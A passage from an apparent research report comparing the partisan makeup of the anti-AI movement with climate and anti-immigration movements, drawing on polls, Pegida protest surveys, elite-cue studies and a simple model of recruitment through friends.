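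Party gaps are smaller on AI than on climate change, but they may be opening faster. Most gaps on AI were between 5 and 30 points in 2026, and Republicans were still the more worried party in 2023. The gap on climate change took 11 years to grow from almost nothing to about 35 points. The survey questions differ too much for an exact comparison of speed.

Opinion can begin to sort by party quickly, as it did in the autumn of 1997, when President Clinton and Vice President Gore were campaigning for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming on American public opinion* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) compared national surveys from before and after the campaign. Overall opinion had barely changed, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's view and strong Republicans away from it. These shifts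 largely cancelled out in the national total.

That July, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The 2025 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws was about as one-sided, at 99 to 1. Agreeing almost unanimously on a narrow question did not stop the parties from dividing over climate, and there is no obvious reason why it should stop them from dividing over AI.

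Members of Congress have spent years explaining climate change to the public in party terms. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) analyses their speeches on the subject between 1996 and 2015 and finds that their attention rose and fell with news stories and outside events. An AI accident that makes the news could therefore prompt a burst of speeches about AI, and voters would notice which party was making them.

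### Democratic leaders or industry money?

Most people can't check climate science for themselves. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) argues that they instinctively take shortcuts instead, such as following their party or news outlets they like, and that these shortcuts are often unreliable. A cue from the other party can also influence people, by showing them which opinion their opponents hold.

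*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of whether a conservative doubted global warming, but it did not predict whether they rejected evolution. This suggests that conservatives learned their doubts about the climate from politicians and commentators, but not their doubts about evolution.

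Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, try to identify which politicians influenced climate scepticism. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of scepticism from 2001 to 2014 and an annual one from 1986. They then used software to measure how often party leaders' messages, and other possible causes of scepticism, appeared in the news. Finally, they tested whether changes in the news predicted later changes in opinion, as they would if leaders' messages were driving opinion, or whether opinion changed first, as it would if Democratic leaders had spoken up in response to Republican scepticism.

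Politicians' messages about climate change came before changes in public opinion. ZME Science (2020) quotes the finding that cues from Democratic leaders were the most consistent predictor of scepticism, including among Republican supporters. Republican doubt grew after news coverage of Democrats supporting climate science increased. According to Big Think, changes in opinion did not predict changes in the cues. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment in which about 3,000 Americans read a statement about the scientific consensus together with a cue from a Democrat or a Republican. The cues made some participants more sceptical, which supports the idea that politicians' cues can cause doubt as well as precede it.

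The timing has other possible explanations. A climate bill might lead Democrats to give speeches and coal companies to buy advertisements in the same month, and the advertisements could be what persuades people. The quarterly series has only 56 points, which is few for separating causes that rise and fall together. Because the polls question different people each time, they also can't distinguish Republicans who change their minds from worried Republicans who leave the party. The experiment avoids these problems, but its participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and reading a single message in a survey is a poor substitute for following years of news.

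The older explanation puts most of the blame on industry and conservative think tanks. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Oreskes and Conway, describes how a small group of scientists, some with ties to industry, cast doubt on the dangers of tobacco and later on global warming. *The organisation of denial* (Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman, 2008) examined 141 books that played down environmental problems and linked more than 92% to conservative think tanks. *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (Farrell, 2016) studied two decades of writing by groups opposed to action on climate change and found that those with corporate funding were more likely to have produced divisive material.

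These studies are good evidence that somebody organised and paid for the doubt, but weaker evidence of how many voters it reached. The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank that often criticises other environmentalists, argues that coverage even in mainstream conservative outlets was more mixed than people remember. In its view, Republicans heard a great deal about the dangers of climate change, but mostly from politicians they disliked.

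The timing doesn't fit the industry explanation well either. Oil, coal and car companies set up a lobby group, the Global Climate Coalition, in 1989, and eight years later Republican and Democratic voters still gave similar answers about climate change. Doubt might take that long to spread, or it might have reached Republican politicians first, through meetings and briefings that an analysis of the news would miss. Both explanations are probably partly right. A Republican who disliked Al Gore had a motive to reject his warning, and the think tanks supplied arguments for doing so.

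If Merkley and Stecula are right, Democrats who warn about AI may make Republicans less worried about it. Democrats can hold hearings in the new Congress, which would be a good test of this, especially if a pollster questioned the same Republicans before and after. There was little sign of a backlash in 2026. Republican opposition to local data centres rose between Annenberg's two surveys, in a year when many Democrats were campaigning against technology companies, though it might have risen further without those campaigns. Republican concern about AI fell between 2023 and 2025, but Trump's embrace of the industry is at least as likely a cause as anything Democrats did.

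If the industry explanation is right, Democrats won't help much by keeping quiet. The outcome depends on whether AI companies and their investors pay for a campaign that conservative institutions then take up. Leading the Future's $126 million shows that the money exists. Without having to claim that AI is safe, such a campaign could argue that regulation helps China or that the movement is a front for the left, as Townhall has already argued about Humans First.

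### What AI has that climate change lacked

AI executives have themselves warned about the dangers of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Exxon's scientists also predicted global warming from the late 1970s onwards, but the company spent much of the following decades publicly questioning the science. If one of these AI companies did the same, it would have to explain why its own chief executive had signed the statement. Anthropic has also paid for a campaign for stricter rules, and it is hard to think of an oil company that did anything similar in the 1990s.

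The warnings also have drawbacks for the movement. A listener can dismiss them as advertising, since a product that might end the world sounds very powerful. They are also less convincing as a reason to stop because they come from people who keep building the technology. And executives who agree about the danger can still fight over what to do about it. OpenAI's president, for example, is one of Leading the Future's main donors.

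AI also has prominent critics on the right, including Josh Hawley, Ron DeSantis and Steve Bannon, so a Republican who worries about AI doesn't have to side with Democrats. Climate campaigners once had Republican allies too. John McCain, the party's presidential candidate in 2008, supported a limit on carbon emissions with permits that companies could trade. Within a few years hardly any Republicans in Congress would vote for such a limit. Hawley and DeSantis may hold their position for longer because most Republican voters want more regulation of AI, but McCain's example suggests that a few well-known politicians can't stop their party from changing its position.

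Some conservative objections to AI may be more like doubts about evolution than doubts about the climate. If religious conservatives such as Michael Grayston, the Texas pastor, object to AI because of what they believe about marriage or the human soul, Trump's enthusiasm for AI may not change their views much, just as following the news made no difference to what conservatives thought about evolution. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI.

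It is even harder for a party leader to persuade voters not to worry about data centres. Bart Snyder, the Indiana farmer, could judge for himself whether he wanted one near his house. Extinction is much more like climate change, because most people can't judge the risk for themselves and the experts' arguments are technical. Politicians should therefore find it easier to change Republicans' views on extinction than their views on a local data centre. The polls don't show this yet. In the ABC poll, the party gap was 23 points for data centres and 16 for extinction. But politicians have talked far less about extinction than about data centres, so voters may not have had many cues to follow.

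## How does the anti-AI movement compare with anti-immigration movements?

Anti-immigration protesters are mostly on the right. But in the United States, some environmentalists and trade unions also used to want less immigration, and restricting it took decades to become a Republican cause. Opponents of immigration and opponents of AI both often say that powerful people are forcing a change on everyone else and making ordinary work worth less.

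### Who marched with Pegida

The most detailed surveys of anti-immigration protesters come from Dresden, in eastern Germany. Pegida (a German abbreviation of "Patriotic Europeans against the Islamisation of the Occident") first marched there in October 2014 with about 300 people. On 12 January 2015 the police estimated the crowd at 25,000. The organisers had told marchers not to speak to journalists, and many marchers didn't trust academics either.

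For *Wer geht zu PEGIDA und warum?* (2015), Vorländer, Herold and Schäller questioned marchers in person at three rallies that winter. They chose not to use an online questionnaire, partly because they expected younger and better-educated marchers to be more likely to fill it in. Of the 1,106 people they approached, 64.1% refused, and they interviewed the other 397.

Most respondents (62.1%) said they felt attached to no party. Another 16.8% named Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing party founded in 2013, 8.9% named the centre-right Christian Democrats and 3.7% the far-right NPD. About 5% named one of the three main left-leaning parties. These figures could be far off because 709 people refused to take part. The 67 people who named AfD were 6% of everyone the team approached, but the share attached to AfD would be 70% if everyone who refused also felt attached to it.

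Rucht and colleagues (2015), in *Protestforschung am Limit*, used an online questionnaire for the march on 12 January. Their teams approached 1,800 people; 670 took a flyer and 123 answered the questionnaire. Some of those who refused shouted that someone was paying the researchers. Of the 117 people who answered a question about left and right, 48.7% chose the centre, 33.3% the right and 1.7% the extreme right. Yet 89% of respondents with a voting intention said they would vote for AfD if there were an election that Sunday.

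The two teams surveyed overlapping crowds, but one reported that 17% of marchers were AfD supporters and the other reported 89%. Some of the difference must come from who answered, and Rucht and colleagues warn that their results don't describe Pegida as a whole. The teams also asked different questions. Someone can plan to vote for a party less than two years old without feeling attached to it, and while still placing themselves in the centre. Rucht and colleagues suspect that some marchers chose "centre" tactically, to counter Pegida's reputation. A survey of a march against AI would likewise need to ask both how people plan to vote and whether they feel attached to a party.

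Pegida's marchers moved towards AfD during 2015. *"Rassisten, Extremisten, Vulgärdemokraten!" Hat sich PEGIDA radikalisiert?* (Patzelt 2016) compares a survey from January 2015 with one from January 2016, which had 386 interviews and a 37% response rate. The share who intended to vote for AfD rose from 58% to 82%, and the share who intended not to vote fell from 32% to 11%. But the share who placed themselves right of centre barely changed, from 27% to 29%. This looks like sorting, with marchers finding a party but not coming to think of themselves as more right-wing. Some of their views did harden, though, and the share willing to accept asylum seekers and refugees from civil wars fell from 73% to 51%.

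Some of this change may have come from people who didn't like AfD leaving the marches, rather than from people changing their minds. *Pegida im Wandel?* (Reuband 2016) reports that the crowds had shrunk to between about 3,000 and 6,000 by early 2016, and that the average marcher had attended about 26 rallies, up from about four.

Reuband also disputes the idea that Pegida's supporters are unusually hard to survey. He handed out postal questionnaires in December 2015, and two-thirds of the people he approached took one. He got 331 back, a return rate of 41%, compared with an average of 33% in 51 surveys of other demonstrations. Twenty-two percent of his respondents had come alone, about the same share as at Extinction Rebellion's climate protests in London.

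None of these surveys is strictly representative. In *The PEGIDA Demonstrators*, Vorländer, Herold and Schäller (2018) think the surveys probably all include too many educated marchers and too many talkative ones, but together still give a reliable picture.

### Immigration and the Tea Party

Tea Party members cared a great deal about immigration as well as the size of government. Theda Skocpol and Vanessa Williamson, then both at Harvard, attended Tea Party meetings and interviewed scores of members in Massachusetts, Virginia and Arizona, according to Harvard Gazette's *Your grandparents' Tea Party* (2012). The members they met voted Republican and were mostly white, middle class and over 45. Harvard Magazine's *Vanessa Williamson and Theda Skocpol study Tea Party conservatism* (2012) reports that members hated President Obama, whom they saw as a symbol of high spending, benefits for freeloaders,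 and immigration. Mother Jones describes opposition to immigration as probably the strongest passion among ordinary members.

These interviews explain what members believed better than a questionnaire could, but they can't show how common each belief was. They reveal an exception to the members' dislike of government. Skocpol and Williamson write in *Making Sense of the Tea Party* that members opposed regulation of business but wanted "draconian government steps to block illegal immigration". A conservative who dislikes regulation can also make an exception for AI. Amy Kremer, who went from the Tea Party to chairing Humans First, appears to have done this.

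The Tea Party's funders and members also wanted different things. Harvard Magazine reports that members might support Social Security, the public pension, while the wealthy advocacy groups behind the movement wanted to restructure it radically. The movement's funding was therefore a poor guide to its members' views, and the same may be true of Humans First.

### When environmentalists and unions wanted less immigration

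John Tanton, an eye doctor from Michigan, founded several of the most important American anti-immigration groups, and came to the issue through conservation and birth control. He and his wife organised one of Michigan's first Planned Parenthood associations in 1965, according to the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. The Bridge Initiative's *Factsheet* adds that he led a local branch of the bird conservation group the Audubon Society and worked on population for the Sierra Club. By the mid-1970s he was president of Zero Population Growth.

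Tanton believed that a growing population would exhaust the land, and that immigration would undo the benefit of falling birth rates. He thought other conservationists didn't take this seriously enough, so in 1979 he founded the Federation for American Immigration Reform (FAIR). The Manhattan Institute says that he readily worked with people who wanted to close the border for entirely different reasons. Someone who joined FAIR to protect forests would have been alongside people who cared mainly about which foreigners were arriving.

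The Sierra Club, a leading environmental group, supported lower immigration for a time. *Nativists and Environmentalists* (2010), a timeline on a blog, quotes a 1989 statement in which the club said immigration should be low enough to let the US population stabilise. The club said it cared only about how many immigrants came, not who they were. It later adopted a neutral position, and in 1998 its members voted by about 60% to 40% to keep that position rather than campaign for less immigration. Restrictionists later tried and failed to take over the club's board, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Leader of Sierra Club Takeover Effort Resurfaces With New Anti-Immigrant Warning* (2009). The Sierra Club's *Population Control and Immigration* now says the club must take responsibility for the part racism played in its history.

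Trade unions changed sides at about the same time. In 1986 the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, supported Congress's new penalties for employers who hired undocumented immigrants. In February 2000 it called for the penalties to be repealed and for undocumented workers already in the country to be given legal status. Unions had started to recruit immigrants in hotels, cleaning and other services, and employers could threaten to report undocumented workers who tried to organise.

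Software can't join a union, so unions are unlikely to change their minds about AI for the reason they did about immigration. But building-trades unions can gain members from building data centres, which is why they have sided with the technology companies. Unions that represent actors or teachers don't gain members this way, so the labour movement may stay divided over AI for longer than it did over immigration.

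### The party gap on immigration

In 1994, 32% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans thought immigrants strengthened the country, according to the Pew Research Center. By 2017 the figures were 84% and 42%. As with climate change, Democrats' views changed more than Republicans' did.

Gallup has asked since 1965 whether immigration should increase, decrease or stay the same. Mediaite's *Stunning New Poll Shows Support for Trump Immigration Crackdown Has Cratered* (2025) gives the results by party. In 2024, 88% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats wanted less immigration, a 60-point gap. A year later the figures were 48% and 16%, a 32-point gap. The parties were still about that far apart in June 2026, when Gallup found that 48% of Republicans wanted less immigration and 47% of Democrats wanted more.

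The gap nearly halved in a year, mostly because Republicans changed their answers after Trump returned to office. Gallup's *Surge in U.S. Concern About Immigration Has Abated* (2025) reports that the share of all Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 55% to 30%, and Gallup (2026) puts it at 29%. Respondents compare the level they want with the present one, so a Republican who thinks Trump has already cut immigration enough may no longer ask for a further cut. That can't be the only reason, because about two-thirds of Republicans also called immigration good for the country, up from 39% the year before (Fortune, 2025).

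Polls about AI could change just as quickly. People's answers to whether the government has done too little to regulate AI also depend on current policy. If Trump signed a strict AI law, many Republicans might stop saying that the government had done too little, even if they were as worried about AI as before.

Republicans and Democrats remain much further apart on Trump's immigration policy than on immigration itself. AP-NORC's *Trump’s approval on immigration remains steady* (2026) found that 81% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats approved of how he was handling immigration. This 74-point gap is close to the roughly 75-point gap Annenberg found when people compared Harris with Trump on the issue.

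*Immigration Clashes, Party Polarization, and Republican Radicalization* tracks state and national party platforms since 1980 and finds that the Republican shift toward restricting immigration began before the Tea Party. It suggests that the interest groups allied with each party, repeated failures to reach a compromise in Congress and large protests, including immigrants' marches in 2006, pushed the parties apart. The study is descriptive and doesn't test these causes. If it is right about Congress, though, the fate of the AI bill that Obernolte and Trahan sponsor could matter even to people who don't care about its details, because a failed compromise gives both parties someone to blame.

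### Jobs, towns and a way of life

Opponents of immigration and opponents of AI make almost the same argument about jobs. The first group says that employers bring in people who will work for less, and the second says that employers bring in software that costs almost nothing. In both arguments, employers gain at their workers' expense, so it isn't surprising that unions have made both.

Economists have mostly found that immigration has little effect on the average wages of people born in the country. This finding may not carry over to AI, because immigrants create work for other people when they rent homes, eat out and get their hair cut, and an AI system does none of this. Whoever saves money by using AI may spend it, but perhaps not in the town where the jobs were.

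Both movements also appeal to local control, since residents may learn that a hostel for asylum seekers or a data centre is coming to their town only after somebody else has agreed to it. People on the left and the right tend to make this argument when national policy goes against them. In the United States, Democratic cities often cite local control when they refuse to help with immigration enforcement, and Republican states cite it when they oppose Trump's attempts to override their AI laws.

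Many people in both movements also fear for a way of life. More than 80% of the marchers in Rucht and colleagues' survey were very afraid of losing their national identity and culture. Fewer were afraid of becoming poorer themselves or of dying in a terrorist attack. There were hardly any Muslims in Saxony, the state around Dresden, where the government put their share of the population below 0.1% in 2010. Most marchers knew that the share was small. They were protesting mainly about a future they expected, as AI-risk advocates do. (Opponents of data centres are usually protesting about a particular field.)

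Finally, both movements blame the people in charge. When Vorländer and colleagues asked marchers why they had come, 71.3% expressed dissatisfaction with politics and 34.5% criticised the media. Only 31.2% expressed fundamental reservations about immigrants or asylum seekers, though the real share may be higher, because a marcher might rather complain to a stranger about politicians than about immigrants. Patzelt found that 78% thought economic conditions in Germany were unjust and 75% thought globalisation was bad for the country. Many people on the left would agree. Resentment of a change imposed from above isn't obviously left-wing or right-wing until a party takes it up, as AfD did in Dresden.

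### National conservatives on AI

National conservatives are the part of the American right that most wants to restrict immigration and protect domestic industry from foreign trade. Several speakers attacked AI at NatCon, their conference in Washington in September 2025. The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025) notes that earlier conferences had discussed technology mainly in connection with censorship, economic concentration and American culture.

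Senator Josh Hawley directed his speech against transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits. According to his office's *ICYMI* (2025), he said that America rests on the worth and liberty of the "common man", that transhumanists reject that worth, and that AI threatens that liberty. He wanted policy to serve working Americans rather than concentrate power in an elite. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* reports that Rachel Bovard, one of the organisers, also denounced transhumanism and said in her opening speech that conservatism was about human dignity.

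Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, went furthest. *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* reproduces a press report in which he calls for a holy war against AI developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". Later, speaking from the audience, he confronted Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, who had just praised technology founders as heroes in a speech. Miller told him that the AI industry shared almost no ideology with national conservatism.

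Views at the conference were mixed, and UnHerd (2025) notes that the programme also included technology enthusiasts. One audience member nevertheless argued that AI was a bigger threat to national conservatism than the Chinese Communist Party. This ranking is striking because the Trump administration often presents AI as a race with China.

Some of the argument against AI repeats the national conservative case on immigration and trade. In Hawley's speech, as in many speeches about factories moving to Mexico, workers lose and an elite that feels no loyalty to them gains. The phrase "traitors to our nation" could come from either debate, but "betrayers of our species" fits only the one about AI. The argument about human dignity concerns what people are, whereas the argument about immigration concerns who belongs in a country. A Mexican worker is an outsider in Hawley's politics of trade, but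 he is on the same side as an American worker when machines threaten them both.

### Is the resemblance only superficial?

An AI-risk advocate could object that the two causes are alike only in their rhetoric. Anti-immigration movements want to protect one group by keeping another out, whereas a treaty that stopped AI from killing everyone would protect immigrants and natives in every country. Immigration controls can also send people back to a war, which a rule against building an AI system doesn't do. Most people who think immigration controls are cruel could therefore support a pause on AI without contradicting themselves.

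This is a good reply to the claim that opposing AI is a kind of xenophobia. It might weaken if AI systems came to have feelings or interests, which some philosophers think is possible. It also fits some parts of the anti-AI movement better than others. Residents who block a data centre may move it to another county, and a union that limits AI in film-making protects its own members first.

The moral difference probably affects who opposes each movement. Reuband reports that more Dresden residents said they had demonstrated against Pegida than with it, and that most rejected the movement. AI protesters have critics and rich opponents, but hardly anyone marches against them. Someone who joins PauseAI therefore risks less than someone who joins Pegida, whose neighbours might be among the counter-demonstrators.

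The causes also differ in what one country can do alone. A government can restrict immigration without other countries' agreement, but an American pause on AI would not bind China. PauseAI therefore proposes a treaty, and nationalists tend to distrust treaties. Miller and PauseAI may agree that AI companies should stop, but they could easily disagree about who should force them to.

A threat to everyone can still become a partisan issue. Climate change threatens everyone, and Americans are about as divided on it as on anything. Tanton's original argument also described a threat to everyone, since crowded land and exhausted resources would harm all residents. He began among environmentalists and birth-control campaigners, but the organisations he founded ended up allied with the right. People judged the cause partly by its new supporters, and many of its earlier supporters left.

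### The three movements side by side

The gaps in public opinion below come from questions about different things, so they show roughly how divided Americans are on each subject but can't be used to rank the subjects precisely.

| | Anti-AI | Environmental | Anti-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' politics | Among effective altruists, about 16 left-leaning people for each right-leaning one; opponents of data centres are probably much more evenly split | Mostly left; 1 of 232 Extinction Rebellion protesters in London felt closest to the Conservatives | Mostly right; 82% of Pegida marchers intended to vote for AfD in 2016, and Tea Party members voted Republican |
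| Party gap among the American public | Mostly 5 to 30 points in 2026, with Democrats more worried | 53 points in 2021 on whether global warming has begun | 32 points in 2025 on whether to reduce immigration |
| American party leaders' positions | Trump promotes AI, but Republicans are divided; many Democrats campaign against the companies | Both parties passed the laws of the early 1970s; most Republicans in Congress now oppose limits on emissions | Trump leads the case for restriction; most Democratic leaders oppose his measures |
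| Direction of change | Republicans were more worried in 2023, Democrats in 2026 | Almost no gap in 1997, and a wide one since the 2000s | Little gap in 1994 and 60 points in 2024, then a sharp fall |
| Quality of evidence | Many polls of the public; no surveys of campaigners | Long poll series; surveys at marches in several countries, with response rates from 12% to 79% | Long poll series; several surveys of marchers in one German city, with many refusals; interviews with Tea Party members |

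## Does a movement's apparent politics affect who joins it?

A movement's apparent politics probably do affect who joins it, but they can attract people as well as put them off. Most of the evidence comes from protests about other subjects, such as the environment and the Iraq war. Researchers have studied three reasons why a left-leaning movement might stay left-leaning. People tend to protest because someone they know asked them, and friends often share the same politics. Some people agree with a cause but don't want to be associated with its activists. Others overestimate how much of a political group is made up of one type of person, and may assume they wouldn't fit in.

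### Being asked

In *Process and Protest*, Schussman and Soule (2005) used a 1990 American survey to study why some people protest and others don't. They considered whether protesters have more free time and fewer obligations, more interest in politics, or more ties to organisations. Being asked to protest predicted protesting better than any of these. Political interest and ties to organisations still mattered, partly because they made people more likely to be asked.

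Suppose two neighbours are equally worried about AI. One belongs to a union and hears about a march from a colleague, while the other belongs to no organisation and first sees the march on the news the next day. If union members lean left, the march will too, even though the second neighbour never decided to stay away.

Being asked to protest probably has a smaller effect than it appears to, because organisers tend to ask people who are likely to say yes, and some of them would have come anyway. Lim (2010), cited in Walgrave and Wouters's *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (2014), took this into account and found that being asked makes people more likely to protest, but by less than earlier researchers had thought.

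Walgrave and Wouters studied the people who invite others to protests, using questionnaires from 7,490 marchers at 48 European demonstrations. Their teams chose whom to approach by counting rows, as the Fridays for Future researchers did, and about 32% of recipients posted the questionnaire back. Marchers most often invited their partners, families and friends. They also tended to invite the same kind of people as had invited them, so someone invited by a colleague was more likely to invite other colleagues. This could keep a movement within a few social circles for a long time.

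Marchers invited by an acquaintance or a fellow member of an organisation went on to invite more kinds of people than those invited by a partner or friend. Walgrave and Wouters suggest that someone who already has good company for the day has less reason to look for more. They can't rule out the simpler explanation that people with many acquaintances have more people to invite. If Walgrave and Wouters are right, AI-risk groups that grow through close friendships will be slow to reach new circles, and people invited by a pastor or a union branch may go on to invite a wider range of people than those invited by a flatmate.

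Marchers reported their own position on a left-right scale, but not the politics of the people they invited. After adjusting for motivation, ties to organisations and other differences, the researchers found that marchers at the right end of the scale invited about a quarter of a category fewer kinds of people than those at the left end, compared with an average of 1.5 categories. This small difference would make sense if people are shy about inviting friends to an event where their own politics are unusual. Thirty-six of the 48 demonstrations were May Day events or concerned austerity, climate change or energy, so right-leaning marchers were probably in the minority at most of them.

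### What happens when members invite their friends

Recruitment through friends can keep a movement one-sided. In a hypothetical movement of 100 members, 80 lean left and 20 lean right. If each member invites ten friends, nine from their own side and one from the other, the left-leaning members invite 720 people on the left and 80 on the right, while the right-leaning members invite 20 on the left and 180 on the right. In total, 740 of the 1,000 invitations go to people on the left.

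If one in ten people on each side accepts an invitation, 74% of the recruits lean left, compared with 80% of the founders. When those recruits invite their own friends in the same way, 69% of the next round lean left, and later rounds approach 50%. The movement as a whole changes more slowly because the founders are still in it. After two rounds of 100 recruits each, about 74% of the 300 members lean left.

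Now suppose that people on the right accept half as often as people on the left, perhaps because the movement looks left-wing. The first round brings in 74 people from the left and 13 from the right, so 85% of recruits lean left. That share rises to 88% in the next round and settles near 90%, leaving the movement more one-sided than its founders were.

| Assumption about who accepts | Founders on the left | First recruits | Their recruits | Eventually |
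|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides accept equally often | 80% | 74% | 69% | 50% |
| The right accepts 60% as often as the left | 80% | 83% | 84% | 86% |
| The right accepts half as often as the left | 80% | 85% | 88% | 90% |

In this model, recruitment through friends alone doesn't keep a movement one-sided unless members never invite anyone from the other side. Otherwise, right-leaning people must also be less likely to accept an invitation. That could be because of the movement's image, but it could also be because they are less worried about AI.

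The 60% row shows the effect of worry. In the ABC poll, Republicans were 60% as likely as Democrats to see a high risk of human extinction from AI. If only people with that worry accept invitations, and they are all equally willing to, Republicans will accept 60% as often as Democrats. The recruits eventually become 86% left-leaning, even though the movement's politics have put nobody off. The figure would be only about 63% if members invited equal numbers from each side, so recruiting through friends turns a moderate difference in worry into a large difference in membership.

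The imbalance among effective altruists is more extreme, with 16 left-leaning members for every right-leaning one. For a group to settle at that ratio, people on the right would have to accept only about 36% as often as people on the left. The difference in worry about extinction is too small to produce that gap, so something else, such as the group's image, would have to account for the rest.

These results depend heavily on how few friendships cross between the two sides, and the 90% figure is only a guess. If 75% of invitations went to the member's own side, and people on the right still accepted half as often as people on the left, the share of recruits who lean left would settle at about 78%.

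A movement's image can also affect how often its members invite others. A conservative in PauseAI may be happy to march but reluctant to tell her friends about it. If both sides accept invitations equally often but right-leaning members invite half as many people as left-leaning members do, the recruits settle at about 82% left-leaning. The model also doesn't account for people who leave. Right-leaning effective altruists were a little more likely than left-leaning ones to drop out of the EA Survey, and a similar difference among campaigners would push the movement further left.

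### Dislike of the typical activist

People can agree with a cause without wanting to resemble the people who campaign for it. In *The ironic impact of activists*, Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues (2013) found that people saw feminists and environmentalists as eccentric and militant, then tested whether these stereotypes made people less willing to act.

Jarrett (2014), in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, describes the experiments. In one, some students read about a "typical" feminist who took part in rallies, while others read about one who raised money by holding social events. All the students then read an article about the obstacles women face, supposedly written by the feminist they had read about, and said whether they intended to do things such as getting involved in women's rights initiatives. Those who had read about the typical feminist tended to think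 her more militant and eccentric, and they reported fewer intentions to act.

A similar experiment with 140 Americans recruited online used an environmentalist instead. The typical activist's arguments again inspired people less, partly because they didn't want to be associated with him.

These experiments measured what people said they intended to do, which is much easier than going on a march, so they may be a poor guide to who actually turns up. They also varied how militant the activist seemed, not which party the activist supported. A conservative who shouts through a megaphone outside a data centre might fit the stereotype better than a left-wing AI campaigner who runs social events.

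The public may not dislike activists as much as Bashir and colleagues suggest. In the thesis *Perceptions of environmentalists and environmental activists*, Corral found that people had generally positive stereotypes of both groups and pictured them as young and liberal. But people can like a group without feeling that they belong in it, so a 60-year-old Republican might think well of young liberals and still not want to march with them.

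Phil Hazelden, the programmer who disliked the left-wing tone of the London march, fears extinction, so his reaction can't have come from a lack of worry. In his account of the march, he objected to a chant that insulted "techbros", a speech about monopolies and a complaint about nuclear power. He thought the speakers set the tone more than the crowd did, and said the message bothered him more for being generic than for being left-wing. He still thought well of PauseAI and said he might go to another of its protests, though probably not one it organised with a group he disliked.

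People who replied to Hazelden disagreed about how much this mattered. One argued that protest is a left-wing medium, so people who are good at it will always think differently from people like Hazelden. Another pointed out that some people on the left fear extinction too. A full-time PauseAI volunteer said the march was mainly for the general public, journalists and politicians, and thought that sharing it with people who had other worries had increased turnout with little downside. The volunteer and Hazelden could both be right, since a joint march can attract more people than it repels and still lose people like Hazelden.

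Hazelden at least went to the march, and he had a friend among PauseAI's British organisers. Someone who stayed at home because the march looked left-wing would have less reason to write about it, so published accounts probably miss many of the people a movement puts off.

### Strange rather than left-wing

Some AI-risk advocates think their culture puts off more people than their politics do. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the crowd at the San Francisco march in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white. Some of the marchers' signs would have meant little to a passer-by. One used the phrase "consistently candid", an allusion to the OpenAI board's 2023 statement dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman.

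Akshyae Singh, who co-founded an organisation that trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that most people's response to the field is "Who are you guys?" John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the general public, wants ordinary people, rather than "strangers from a foreign land speaking a different language", to talk about AI in their own communities. In a survey about their community's mistakes, 17 prominent AI-safety experts complained mainly that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. All of these people already work on AI risk, so they are guessing why others stay away.

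The shortage of women supports their guess. Transformer cites a 2025 Seismic report that found women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. If concern alone decided who marched, women would have outnumbered men in San Francisco. A left-wing image probably didn't keep them away, because American women lean further left than American men. They may have been less likely to hear about the march or to know anyone who was going. The same things could keep conservatives away, and if so, a less political image wouldn't attract many of them.

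Effective altruists, whom much of the public associates with AI safety, don't have a consistent political image either. A former Biden administration official told Politico that people in Silicon Valley place effective altruists just to the right of Elizabeth Warren, a left-wing Democratic senator, while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". This reputation could put off conservatives in Silicon Valley and progressives in Washington.

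Some people join a movement without a friend bringing them in. Sherman, who had worked in television in Baltimore, says he knew nothing about AI until he came across a 2023 article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known AI-risk advocates, who warned that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. News coverage and books can reach people outside a movement's social circles, although most readers will never act on what they read.

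### Exaggerated ideas about who belongs

Americans greatly overestimate how many of each party's supporters belong to groups that the public associates with that party. In *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), Ahler and Sood found that people thought, on average, that 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when the true figure was about 6%. They thought that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2% did. People made larger errors about the party they opposed than about their own.

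When Ahler and Sood told people the true figures for the other party, they saw its supporters as less extreme and felt closer to them. A protest movement might benefit from a similar correction. Suppose a conservative who worries about AI skips a data-centre meeting because she thinks 98 in 100 people there are on the left. If the real number is 60, learning this could change her mind. But Ahler and Sood measured feelings about party supporters, not willingness to join anything. The correction also helps only if the truth is more reassuring than the stereotype. A conservative who thinks effective altruists lean left by four to one is unlikely to feel more at home when she learns that the ratio is 16 to one.

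The Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 show that a movement with a left-wing image can still attract people who aren't left-wing. *Modern Social Movements* describes a survey in which 4.5% of American adults, which would be more than ten million people, said they had attended one. The media portrayed the protests as left-wing, yet 19% of the participants were Republicans and 20% supported Trump. Republicans were about 26% of the public in the General Social Survey figures cited earlier in describing Astral Codex Ten readers. The two surveys may have defined Republicans differently, but Republicans don't seem to have been badly underrepresented at the protests.

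Unlike a march on OpenAI's offices, though, those protests took place all over the country after a killing that almost everyone had heard about, so a Republican could join one near home without first finding an organisation or knowing an activist. Within the anti-AI movement, the campaigns against data centres most resemble those protests.

### People who join because of the politics

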